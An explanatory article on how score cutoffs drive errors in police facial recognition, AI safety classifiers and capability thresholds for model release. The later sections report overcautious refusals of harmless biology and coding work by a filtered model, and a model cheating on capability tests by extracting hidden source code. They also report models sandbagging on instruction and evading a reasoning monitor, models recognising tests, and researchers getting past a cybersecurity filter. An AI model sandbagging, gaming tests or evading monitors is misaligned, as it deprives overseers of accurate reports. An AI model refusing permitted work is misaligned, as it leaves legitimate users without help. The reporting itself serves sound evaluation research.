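The software's scores differ greatly between groups, and a cutoff in the tail turns that difference into a hundredfold disparity in false positives. The test doesn't show that a tiny score error can do the same. Even with a cutoff three standard deviations above the mean, a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation raises the false positive rate by only about 40%. The difference between groups also acts like a shifted scale for one group, so averaging several noisy scores wouldn't remove it. Some false positives may involve no score error, because two strangers can look very alike.

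Small errors matter more for some groups than for others because the share of scores near the cutoff differs between groups. Lowering the cutoff from 0.80 to 0.75 raises the false positive rate by 28.6 percentage points for Black women and by 3.1 points for White women. In that range, scores that were 0.01 too high would add false positives in about 5.7% of searches for Black women who are not in the database, compared with 0.6% for White women.

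### From the test to real searches

These rates don't apply directly to real police work. The test photographs were mostly clear, and poor images can change the scores of both true and false matches. The national database also has about 100 times as many photographs as the test, which gives the software far more chances to find a lookalike.

The national database's mix of people matters too, because most false matches come from the same group as the person in the probe. In the arrest figures the laboratory used, about 69% of people were White men and 1% were Black women. If the national database has the same mix, it holds more than 400 times as many photographs of White men as the test did, but only about six times as many of Black women. False positives would then be more common for everyone at a given cutoff, but the ratio between groups' false positive rates would probably be smaller than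 in the test.

The laboratory also estimated who would appear in false matches if the probes followed those arrest figures and the test database was evenly balanced. At a cutoff of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the top-ranked strangers, about nine times their share of arrests. White men would make up 29%, less than half their share of arrests.

### A higher cutoff for one month

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a cutoff high enough to reduce it significantly, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Like Meta's change, this moved the cutoff without changing the scores. The share of searches returning a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

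The council and the Home Office have refused to say which cutoff police use. But the Home Office says that at the setting police use, the software returns a true match in over 99% of searches where one exists. In the laboratory's results, that rate fits a cutoff of about 0.80 or lower.

The forces objected that the higher cutoff gave them fewer investigative leads. The council's documents describe "a once effective tactic" that now "returned results of limited benefit". Raising the cutoff from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of true matches on the laboratory's clear photographs, but the change in police use removed three-quarters of all results. Either most of the lost results showed the wrong person, or blurry images from real searches score so low that the higher cutoff also removed many true matches. The 56% and 14% figures include both correct and incorrect results, so we can't tell from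 them which explanation is right.

Police Scotland ran 3,813 face searches on the database in 2023–24 and recorded 57 positive matches or leads, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. If 56% of those searches returned at least one candidate, as happened nationally, fewer than 3% of the lists produced a recorded lead, which suggests that most lists contained only strangers. Incomplete records could partly explain the low rate, and a useful lead in a serious case can justify many wasted searches.

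The forces' position makes sense if reviewers need only a few minutes to check a stranger's photograph and nearly always reject it. Missing a true match could then be much worse than a false positive, which is a reason to set a low cutoff. But the police save the effort of finding a suspect some other way, while a stranger is harmed if the review fails. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London force's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He also pointed out that incorrect matches divert police resources.

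Other critics objected to the secrecy. The Home Office received the first findings between March and October 2024 and the final report in April 2025, according to *Biometrics*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Hanson, 2025). It did not publish the report until that December. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, learned of the bias only the week before it commented on the report. The ICO called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025).

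### Whether officers catch the false matches

The Home Office's main defence is that police review every potential match and treat it as intelligence rather than evidence. This is a real safeguard, and the laboratory's false positive rates do not measure how often people are wrongfully arrested.

Officers who review the matches have a hard job because a search of 19 million photographs picks out the strangers who look most like the suspect. Reviewing every group's matches equally carefully would not remove the disparity between groups. If reviewers wrongly accept one stranger in a hundred from every group, a group with ten times as many false positives will have ten times as many people wrongly treated as suspects. The laboratory left human review out of its test, so its results don't measure how many false matches officers catch.

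By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, but this doesn't cover people whom police questioned and released. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a letter from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights to the Home Secretary, cites allegations of wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors. In one case after the report came out, police arrested an Asian man for a burglary 100 miles away. A single case can't give an error rate, but it shows that the safeguards can fail.

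The police inspectorate found in November 2026 that some officers had relied too heavily on potential matches without enough checks, and that forces didn't always record their searches. CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, summarizes the inspection in its article *Facial recognition technology* (2026). The article reports 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. That is well above even the 56% from before the brief change in 2024, which suggests that police had not gone back to the higher cutoff.

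### The replacement software

Better software can reduce both kinds of error, so police don't have to trade one for the other. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the database was running version 5.5 of Cognitec's product when version 5.9 was available, and that Cognitec said its upgrades had significantly reduced bias.

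The Home Office chose to replace the earlier software with Idemia's, which scores faces on a different scale. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that in the laboratory's test, any cutoff between 3052 and 3981 returned every true match and no strangers in any group. All the true matches scored above that range and all the strangers below it. No scores were near a cutoff in the middle, so a small score error would not have changed any result.

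Real images will probably fill some of that gap. The test was also too small to rule out rare failures. If it included about 60 Black women, as the Cognitec test did, it could have found no false positives even if up to about 5% of Black women would produce one.

Police had not yet tried the new system in real searches by late March 2026. In *Police* (Jones, 2026), a written answer to Parliament, the policing minister Sarah Jones said they would test it in the coming months, before any decision on rolling it out. She did not say what cutoff it would use. It is unclear whether the system has since come into general use, and at what cutoff.

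Even if software can be used fairly at some cutoffs, police can still run it at others. The parliamentary committee asked whether police would have to stay within the settings that showed no significant bias. Answering a separate question, Jones said that one chief constable sets the cutoff for all forces, balancing fairness against the need to find true matches, and that the Home Office issues no guidance on it. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test also leaves later changes to the police as "a matter of operational policy". In November 2026 the government promised new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

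## Safety filters that block requests to AI models

A company that runs an AI chatbot may receive millions of messages a day, far more than its staff could read, and a few of them may ask for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Many companies therefore use a safety filter, which is usually a smaller AI system called a classifier. It scores how likely an exchange is to be harmful and compares the score with a cutoff.

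A filter can score the user's request, the model's answer, or the numbers the model computes while writing the answer. If the score is above the cutoff, the system may refuse to answer, send the exchange to a slower and more accurate check, or pass the request to a less capable model.

### A cheap check followed by a strong one

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published unusually detailed figures on its filters. It calls them Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on artificial examples written to fit a "constitution", a list of rules about which content to allow. The published versions cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original system, which added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

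Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt that system and then improved it in three steps. The old design used one classifier for the request and another for the answer. The first step replaces them with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request, which is more accurate but uses 50% more compute. The second adds a classifier in front that uses about a third as much compute as the main one and passes on only the traffic it flags, roughly 10%. Together, the two classifiers use about 1/3 + 1/10, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the main classifier on all traffic.

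The third design replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. As the protected model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it produces thousands of internal numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability of harm. Because the model already computes these numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. In an example using Google's open Gemma models, a small separate classifier needs about 20,000 times as much computation per token as the probe.

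If the probe's score is above a first cutoff, a stronger classifier scores the exchange too. The final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

with both scores expressed as log-odds, a scale on which 0 means a 50% chance of harm. Suppose the probe gives an exchange 2, an 88% chance of harm, and the classifier gives it −3, about 5%. The combined score is −0.25, or 44%. The stronger check has pulled a suspicious exchange back to the middle of the scale, and a second cutoff decides whether the user gets an answer.

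| System | Computing cost (rebuilt 2025 design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused | Serious failures found by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cheap classifier, then a strong one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

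The last system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, if the rebuilt design costs about as much as the original. The probe sent about 5.5% of ordinary traffic to the second check, and fewer than 1% of those exchanges ended in a refusal.

The two cutoffs therefore carry very different risks. A harmless request just above the first cutoff uses some extra computing and is almost always answered, but a dangerous request just below it never reaches the stronger check. This is a good reason to set the first cutoff low. When Cunningham and colleagues built the two-classifier version, they set the first cutoff to catch the vast majority of harmful examples from earlier tests.

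Combining the probe and the classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. If two scores have equally large, independent errors, averaging them shrinks the error by about 29%, and by the flip formula about 29% fewer outcomes flip. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging shrinks the error by only 2.5%. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, and that adding the probe improved detection more than adding a second classifier did.

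The last column of the table is weaker evidence than it looks. At the rebuilt design's failure rate, testers would expect to find 3.7 serious failures in 198,000 queries, but about one time in nine they would find one or none by chance. False negatives are the errors that matter most here, and they are also the hardest to count.

### What a 0.05% refusal rate measures

The 0.05% figure comes from a "shadow deployment", in which the filter scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025. The figure includes any correct refusals, so it is an upper limit on the share of ordinary traffic that the filter would wrongly refuse. Most of the refusals were probably mistakes, since very few people ask a chatbot about making nerve agents.

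Cunningham and colleagues compare this figure with the 0.38% published for the original system in 2025, which suggests a more than sevenfold improvement. Much of that improvement may not come from the new design. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals across 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19 conversations, so chance alone could have moved it by a tenth of a percentage point. It also counts conversations, while the 2026 figure counts queries, and a conversation with several queries has several chances to trigger the filter. The 2026 team's own version of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, and the new system's refusal rate is about a third lower than that.

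At 10 million requests a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% means 5,000 refusals. Raising the rate to 0.10% would add another 5,000 a day, although the share of requests that get through would fall only from 99.95% to 99.90%. If the scores of harmless requests follow a normal curve, 0.05% of them are more than 3.29 standard deviations above the average, and 0.10% are more than 3.09 above it. Raising every score by a fifth of a standard deviation would therefore double the refusals. As with face matching, a small shift in scores has a large relative effect because the cutoff is far out in the tail.

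The average also hides large differences between users. Suppose 1% of harmless requests are about biology and they account for 80% of the false positives. At an overall rate of 0.05%, the filter would wrongly refuse 4% of harmless biology requests and about 0.01% of other harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues didn't publish a breakdown like this, but they found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

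During long tasks, the filter also applies its cutoff to a user's exchanges many times. If each of 200 exchanges in a coding session had an independent 0.05% chance of a wrongful refusal, about 9.5% of sessions would have at least one. In practice, wrongful refusals probably cluster in particular projects, so fewer sessions would have any, but some would have several.

### The cost of a missed dangerous request

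Dangerous requests are so rare that most of the requests even a good filter blocks are harmless. If one request in a million is dangerous, a filter that blocks 0.05% of traffic, including every dangerous request, will block 10 dangerous requests and about 4,990 harmless ones out of 10 million.

That can still be worthwhile. The formula for deciding when to remove a social media post also applies here, with wrongful blocks in place of wrongful removals. If missing a dangerous request is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the best cutoff is a probability of about 0.01%. At that cutoff, 9,999 out of every 10,000 borderline requests are harmless, but blocking them all does less harm than answering the dangerous one. If a miss is a million times as bad, 5,000 extra wrongful blocks a day are worth accepting as long as they stop at least one dangerous answer every 200 days.

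Nobody can measure that ratio well, and people can use the argument to justify almost any level of strictness if they imagine a large enough harm. The ratio also depends on what the blocked answer would have added. If someone could get the same help from another model or a textbook, a miss adds little harm, however alarming the request sounds.

When a filter misses a request it should block, the consequences for the company can differ greatly from the damage the miss does. Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past its cybersecurity filter, and on 12 June the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model from all users until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including ones from other companies, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5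 had found. By that account, the filter's failure did little or no damage.

Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Losing nearly three weeks of sales to one false negative gives a company a strong reason to accept more false positives, whether or not they benefit the public.

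### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5's filters were already strict before that. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, a practice it calls a "safety margin", and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model because of Fable 5's hacking ability. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* explains that Fable 5 without its safeguards is as capable at hacking as Mythos, a model Anthropic had decided in April not to release to the public.

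Anthropic now sells one underlying model under both names, according to its 9 November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations working in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. Mowshowitz's review of the release, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), confirms that the only difference is Mythos's more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

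A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack could send exactly the same question about growing a pathogen. A classifier that sees only the text must give both requests the same score, so a filter that relies on that score will either block the researcher or let the attacker through, however well the classifier reads the text. Information about who is asking can distinguish the two requests.

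Suppose a malicious user is 50 times as likely as an ordinary user to ask a certain question. If one member of the public in 100,000 is malicious, the chance that someone asking it is malicious is about 1 in 2,000. If checks on applicants reduce the share among verified researchers to one in 10 million, the chance falls to about 1 in 200,000. With a cutoff at 1 in 10,000, the system should block the question from the public and answer it for verified researchers. The decisions differ because the risks differ, not because a small error moved a score across the cutoff.

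Verification also has a cutoff, since an organisation either gets access or doesn't. If a small laboratory narrowly fails to qualify, the public filter will screen every question its staff ask.

### Blocked biology and security work

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it had not finished a more precise classifier and thought the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. When the filter triggered, an older model, Claude Opus, answered instead. Anthropic calls this a "fallback".

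*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests triggered the filters and that some sessions stopped mid-task. Security researchers had similar complaints. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez, reports that simple jobs such as analysing code set off the safeguards.

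According to the news article *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable 5 switched to the older model on the first message of nearly every session on his account, even when the message was "Hello". Random noise near a cutoff wouldn't produce such a regular result. The filter may have been reacting to something else the coding tool sent with the greeting, such as files or instructions from earlier work on disease, though that is a guess.

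According to the same article, it was unclear whether Fable 5's false positive rate was above or below 5%. Published rates for one Claude model are a poor guide to another's because their filters can differ. The rate measured for Sonnet 4.5 was 0.05%, a hundredth of 5%, but its filter covered a much narrower range of topics and had no comparable safety margin.

On 7 August Anthropic announced a retrained biology classifier. Staff had consulted experts and rewritten the rules to allow everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. If the new classifier misses few of the requests it should catch, roughly six in seven of the original blocks were on questions that Anthropic was willing to answer two months later. Questions about virology, toxicology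 and molecular design still went to the older model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology.

A change to the cybersecurity filter followed in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of its coding tool could expect the filter to interrupt them about 60% less often per session. Part of that drop comes from a new rule that lets the model look for flaws in software but not write code to exploit them. Anthropic also describes the change as 60% fewer false positives, but blocking a request that the old rules prohibited was not a classifier error, even if the new rules allow it. Anthropic changed the rules and improved the classifier at the same time, and the published figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

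### What a fallback costs the user

Sending a blocked request to a weaker model creates a smaller jump at the cutoff than refusing it. How much smaller depends on the task. Independent testers and Anthropic have published figures that give some idea of the difference.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks. Fable 5 completed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. When the safeguards diverted a task to Claude Opus 4.8, the success rate was 17.6%. The combined rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so switching models may not explain the whole five-point gap.

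Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 comes closer to isolating the effect of safety filters, because the two models differ only in their safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable scored 55.8%. When Fable's cybersecurity filter intervened, Opus 4.8 completed the task instead.

Blocking requests outright can do far more damage. DeepLearning.AI also reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when its safeguards blocked questions, and its rank fell from second to 94th. Nearly all of the questions are the kind a student might ask before an exam.

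A fallback also changes how strict the filter should be. If handing a harmless request to a weaker model does half as much damage as refusing it, the formula for the best cutoff gives a value about half as high. The filter should then accept more false positives, because each one does less damage. This is sensible as long as users know about the switch. Famulare described the switch as silent, and three weeks after the launch Anthropic said it would notify users when the filter blocked a request.

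### Why the same request can get different treatment

Two people can make the same harmless request in different words and get scores on opposite sides of a cutoff. A classifier learns from examples which words tend to accompany harmful requests, so asking how to "kill" a frozen computer program may score slightly higher than asking how to close it. Rewording a classifier's instructions can have the same effect, as it did in the Bluesky moderation tests.

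People who want a harmful answer can also push a request across a cutoff by making small deliberate changes.

Language models add a source of error that most scoring systems don't have, because they usually generate text partly at random. A setting called the temperature controls the amount of randomness. If a filter is a language model that outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and it assigns "unsafe" a 55% probability, it will output "unsafe" in about 55% of runs, and two runs on the same request will disagree 49.5% of the time. Comparing the 55% with a cutoff gives the same outcome every time, which is a good reason to use the probability instead of the written word.

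A filter that reads the model's answer as well as the user's request can treat the same question differently on different occasions, even if its classifier is perfectly consistent. The model may respond with a general explanation one time and a detailed procedure another, and the procedure may score above the cutoff and be blocked while the explanation gets through.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always choose the most probable next word, but this doesn't guarantee identical answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. In the usual format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order of the additions, so one person's result can depend very slightly on how busy the server is.

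A rounding error that small would almost never push a score across the filter's threshold directly. It is more likely to change the filter's decision by changing the text being scored, because choosing the most probable word is also a hard cutoff. If two words are almost exactly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Every later word depends on that choice, so the rest of the answer may differ and get a noticeably different safety score.

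When a filter checks an answer as the model writes it, a single high score stops the answer. Suppose a classifier wrongly scores above the cutoff on one token in 100,000, and its errors are independent. It would then stop about 1% of 1,000-token answers by mistake. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging their probe's scores over 16 tokens in training and using a similar running average in operation. Averaging 16 independent errors reduces them to a quarter of the size, but neighbouring tokens probably share some of their errors, which would make the benefit smaller.

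The researchers also changed how the probe learns. Two conversations can begin with the same harmless sentences, and only one of them may turn harmful later. Ordinary training would teach the probe to score the shared beginning at around 50%, because half of the conversations that start that way end badly. Harmless text would then score in the middle of the scale. The new method gives most weight to the parts of a conversation that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, so the probe can score the beginning low and raise the score only if the conversation turns harmful. With both changes, about 1.4% of some 7,000 attempts to get harmful answers got past the probe, at a cutoff that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

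### New classifiers behind an old cutoff

OpenAI's *Moderation* is the guide to a free service that scores text and images for other companies. The guide warns that OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the service's model, so rules built on the scores "may need recalibration over time". It also advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

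The guide's example is a frame from a war film that scores 0.86 for violence and 0.377 for graphic violence. The service flags it only for violence. A video site that blocks anything above 0.40 for graphic violence would allow this frame. If the next version of the model gives the same frame 0.41, the site would start blocking it, although neither the frame nor the site's rule has changed. Developers who request the "latest" version can get the new model without editing their own code.

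OpenAI has tried to reduce how much scores change between model versions. Kivlichan writes in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that the new model's scores are better calibrated than the old model's and will be much more consistent across future versions. With good calibration, a score of 0.8 means the same thing in every version, but an item that scores above 0.8 in one version may still score below it in another.

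A single cutoff would also work better for some categories than for others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) rates each category by the share of flagged items that are real violations, averaged as the cutoff is lowered to catch more violations. A perfect rating is 1, and the ratings range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. This measure tends to be lower for rare violations, so part of the gap may come from how common each violation is in the test data. The figures date from the model's release in September 2024.

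Updating a classifier can change which requests are refused even if the total number of refusals stays the same. Suppose an old and a new classifier each refuse 0.05% of harmless requests, or 5,000 out of 10 million a day, and their scores follow normal curves. The table shows how many of those 5,000 refusals would fall on different requests after the update.

| Correlation between old and new scores | Requests newly refused | Requests newly allowed | Share of refusals that change |
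|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | 20% |
| 0.90 | about 2,900 | about 2,900 | 59% |

The old classifier would have allowed most of the requests that the new one refused, even though a correlation of 0.90 would usually count as close agreement. The two sets of refusals overlap so little because the cutoff is far out in the tail, where most refused requests are only slightly above it. A company that watched only its total refusal rate would see no change.

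Cunningham and colleagues reset the cutoff for each new classifier. For several of their designs, they chose the score that 0.1% of conversations exceed in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This gives those designs the same refusal rate on WildChat but not on other traffic. The rebuilt 2025 design and the single-classifier design both refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's traffic, respectively. A company that resets its cutoffs this way still needs to check them on its own users' requests, and ideally on groups such as biologists who send many requests near the cutoff.

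Outsiders who measure a filter have to repeat their tests after each update, and they may not know that one has happened. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a test that put harmless academic questions to Fable 5, warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier on its servers without changing the model. The error rates it reports describe the filter on the day of the test and may no longer hold, even if the model's name is the same.

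## Capability thresholds that decide how an AI model is released

The strictest safety filters cost money and interrupt legitimate work, so AI developers have to decide which of their models need them. The leading developers decide partly by using capability thresholds, which are cutoffs they set in advance for a model's test results. Before a release, they test whether the model could, for example, help a beginner make a biological weapon or break into well-protected computers. If the results reach a threshold, the company adds stronger safeguards, restricts who can use the model or delays the release. This practice is called capability gating.

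A capability threshold decides how one model is released to everyone who uses it, so errors can't cancel out across many decisions. The formula for flip rates is little help here because it counts flips across thousands of cases. But the company can spend weeks on the decision, test the model again and reverse the decision later. Since each new model tends to be somewhat more capable than the last, one will eventually fall close to the threshold.

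### Where three developers draw their lines

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Its two levels are High, for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for capabilities that could open new ones. Under the framework, OpenAI may not release a model at High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at Critical needs safeguards while it is still in development.

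OpenAI defines both levels in words. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. No test score corresponds exactly to that description, so OpenAI also sets "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest a model may have reached a level. People then judge how strong that evidence is.

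Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, tied each level of capability to a package of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. The company promised to pause development if it couldn't put the next package in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. One lesson behind the rewrite was growing uncertainty about when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, according to the newsletter article *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*. The July update, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has chapters on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and Risk Reports, with rules for outside review.

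Google DeepMind calls its lines Critical Capability Levels. An update to its framework added one for "harmful manipulation", as Winsome Marketing reported.

| Developer | What it measures | Where the line is | What it does with an uncertain result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Test scores, expert trials and outside testing | Written definitions of High and Critical, with a guide score for each test | It can treat the model as having reached the level |
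| Anthropic, before February 2026 | Test scores and expert judgment | Written thresholds, each tied to a safety level | It applies the higher level unless the model is clearly below the threshold |
| Anthropic, since then | Overall risk, in regular reports | Capability levels remain, largely as recommendations for the industry | It argues the case in a report, which outsiders sometimes review |
| Google DeepMind | "Early warning" tests | Critical Capability Levels, with lower alert thresholds on the tests | An alert leads to a closer assessment before the model reaches the level |

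### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a 50% success rate and tests models on a random sample of all the questions it might have asked. A model that would get 48% of all those questions right is below the threshold, but it has about a 38% chance of scoring at least 50% on a test of 100 questions. On a test of 1,000 questions, the chance is about 11%.

| True success rate | Chance of scoring at least 50% on 100 questions | Chance on 1,000 questions |
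|---|---|---|
| 45% | 18% | 0.1% |
| 48% | 38% | 11% |
| 52% | 69% | 90% |
| 55% | 87% | 99.9% |

Many real tests have fewer than 100 questions, because good questions are expensive to write. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model it released in September, includes a test built from 41 real bugs in the company's research and another with 60 questions on laboratory know-how. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its score on 60 questions has a standard error of about five percentage points.

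The threshold can also contain sampling error. On a test of fixing failed biology experiments, OpenAI's guide score is 36.4%, the 80th percentile among 12 experts with PhDs. If those 12 were a random sample of such experts, there was about a 7% chance that all of them would score below the true 80th percentile. Testing the model on more questions wouldn't correct an error in the threshold.

Most of GPT-6 Astra's results were too far from their thresholds for small errors to matter. For instance, it scored 56% on a virology test with a guide score of 31%.

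### Errors that more questions don't remove

A score measures what a model did with particular instructions and tools, which may be less than it can do. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound because better prompts, extra training or longer runs might bring out more ability.

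Refusals can make a model score well below its ability. On the 60-question test, which has a guide score of 80%, GPT-6 Astra answered 38 questions correctly, or 63%. OpenAI also calculated a score that counts refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, which added 16 questions and raised the score to 90%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested the model separately, leaves refused questions out of its scores, which would give 38 out of 44 here, or 86%. The same answers are therefore below the guide score under the first scoring rule and above it under the other two.

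The cautious rule seems right, because someone might get past the refusals. It probably didn't change the overall outcome, since two of the other three biology tests exceeded their guide scores without the adjustment. OpenAI also tests a "helpful-only" version on more advanced biology, where it trains its models to refuse many requests.

Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, stores its notes and feeds results back to it. Changing the scaffolding can matter more than changing the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffolding and 99.9% with an alternative, according to EconoTimes (2026). The software developer Willison explains that the alternative let the model reuse its earlier reasoning from one step to the next. It was also cheaper to run. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure danger, but scores on a hacking test could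 also depend on the scaffolding. A developer that tests a model with weak scaffolding learns little about what users will be able to do with better scaffolding a month later.

Taking the highest of several results has the opposite effect. If the model with a true rate of 48% took five independent versions of the 100-question test, it would have a 91% chance of reaching 50% at least once. On one protein test, OpenAI's card reports the higher score from two versions of Astra, 0.40 rather than 0.35. The choice made no difference because both scores were below the guide score of 0.60.

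Counting the best of several attempts is sometimes reasonable. ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds completely. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would earn full credit on about 83% of the flaws. That score is a fair measure of what an attacker with time to retry could do, but comparing it with a threshold based on single attempts would be misleading.

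Scores can also be too high because a model has already seen the answers or picks up hints from the test itself. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that the model's training data had covered some of the flaws. In one task, the model couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it used a different one it remembered. OpenAI then built a version of the test from 20 flaws made public more recently. In a protein test that OpenAI has since retired, some unfinished versions of the model worked out how many correct answers to expect because a setting in the test software had "single_true" in its name.

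The hardest error to rule out is sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI also used another system to monitor the model's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When the model was told to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly 100% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly.

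OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform, so the experiment doesn't show that the model does so without being told. Still, a 16-point drop is three times the standard error of the 60-question test. According to the OpenAI card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), November's GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects future models in the series to recognize every test unless OpenAI changes course.

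### The width of METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to about a day. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. The top of that interval is eight times the bottom, or three doublings. If time horizons double every four months, the interval covers a year of progress. Understanding AI reports an even wider interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours.

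The intervals are wide because the best models now solve some of the hardest tasks in the set, so there is little data to show where their ability ends. In January METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how correcting a statistical mistake lowered recent models' estimates by up to 20%, which is small compared with the intervals.

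GPT-5.6 Sol caused a bigger problem because it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate depends heavily on how METR counts the cheating attempts, and R&D World reports the estimate with them left out.

| How METR treats attempts that involve cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
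|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

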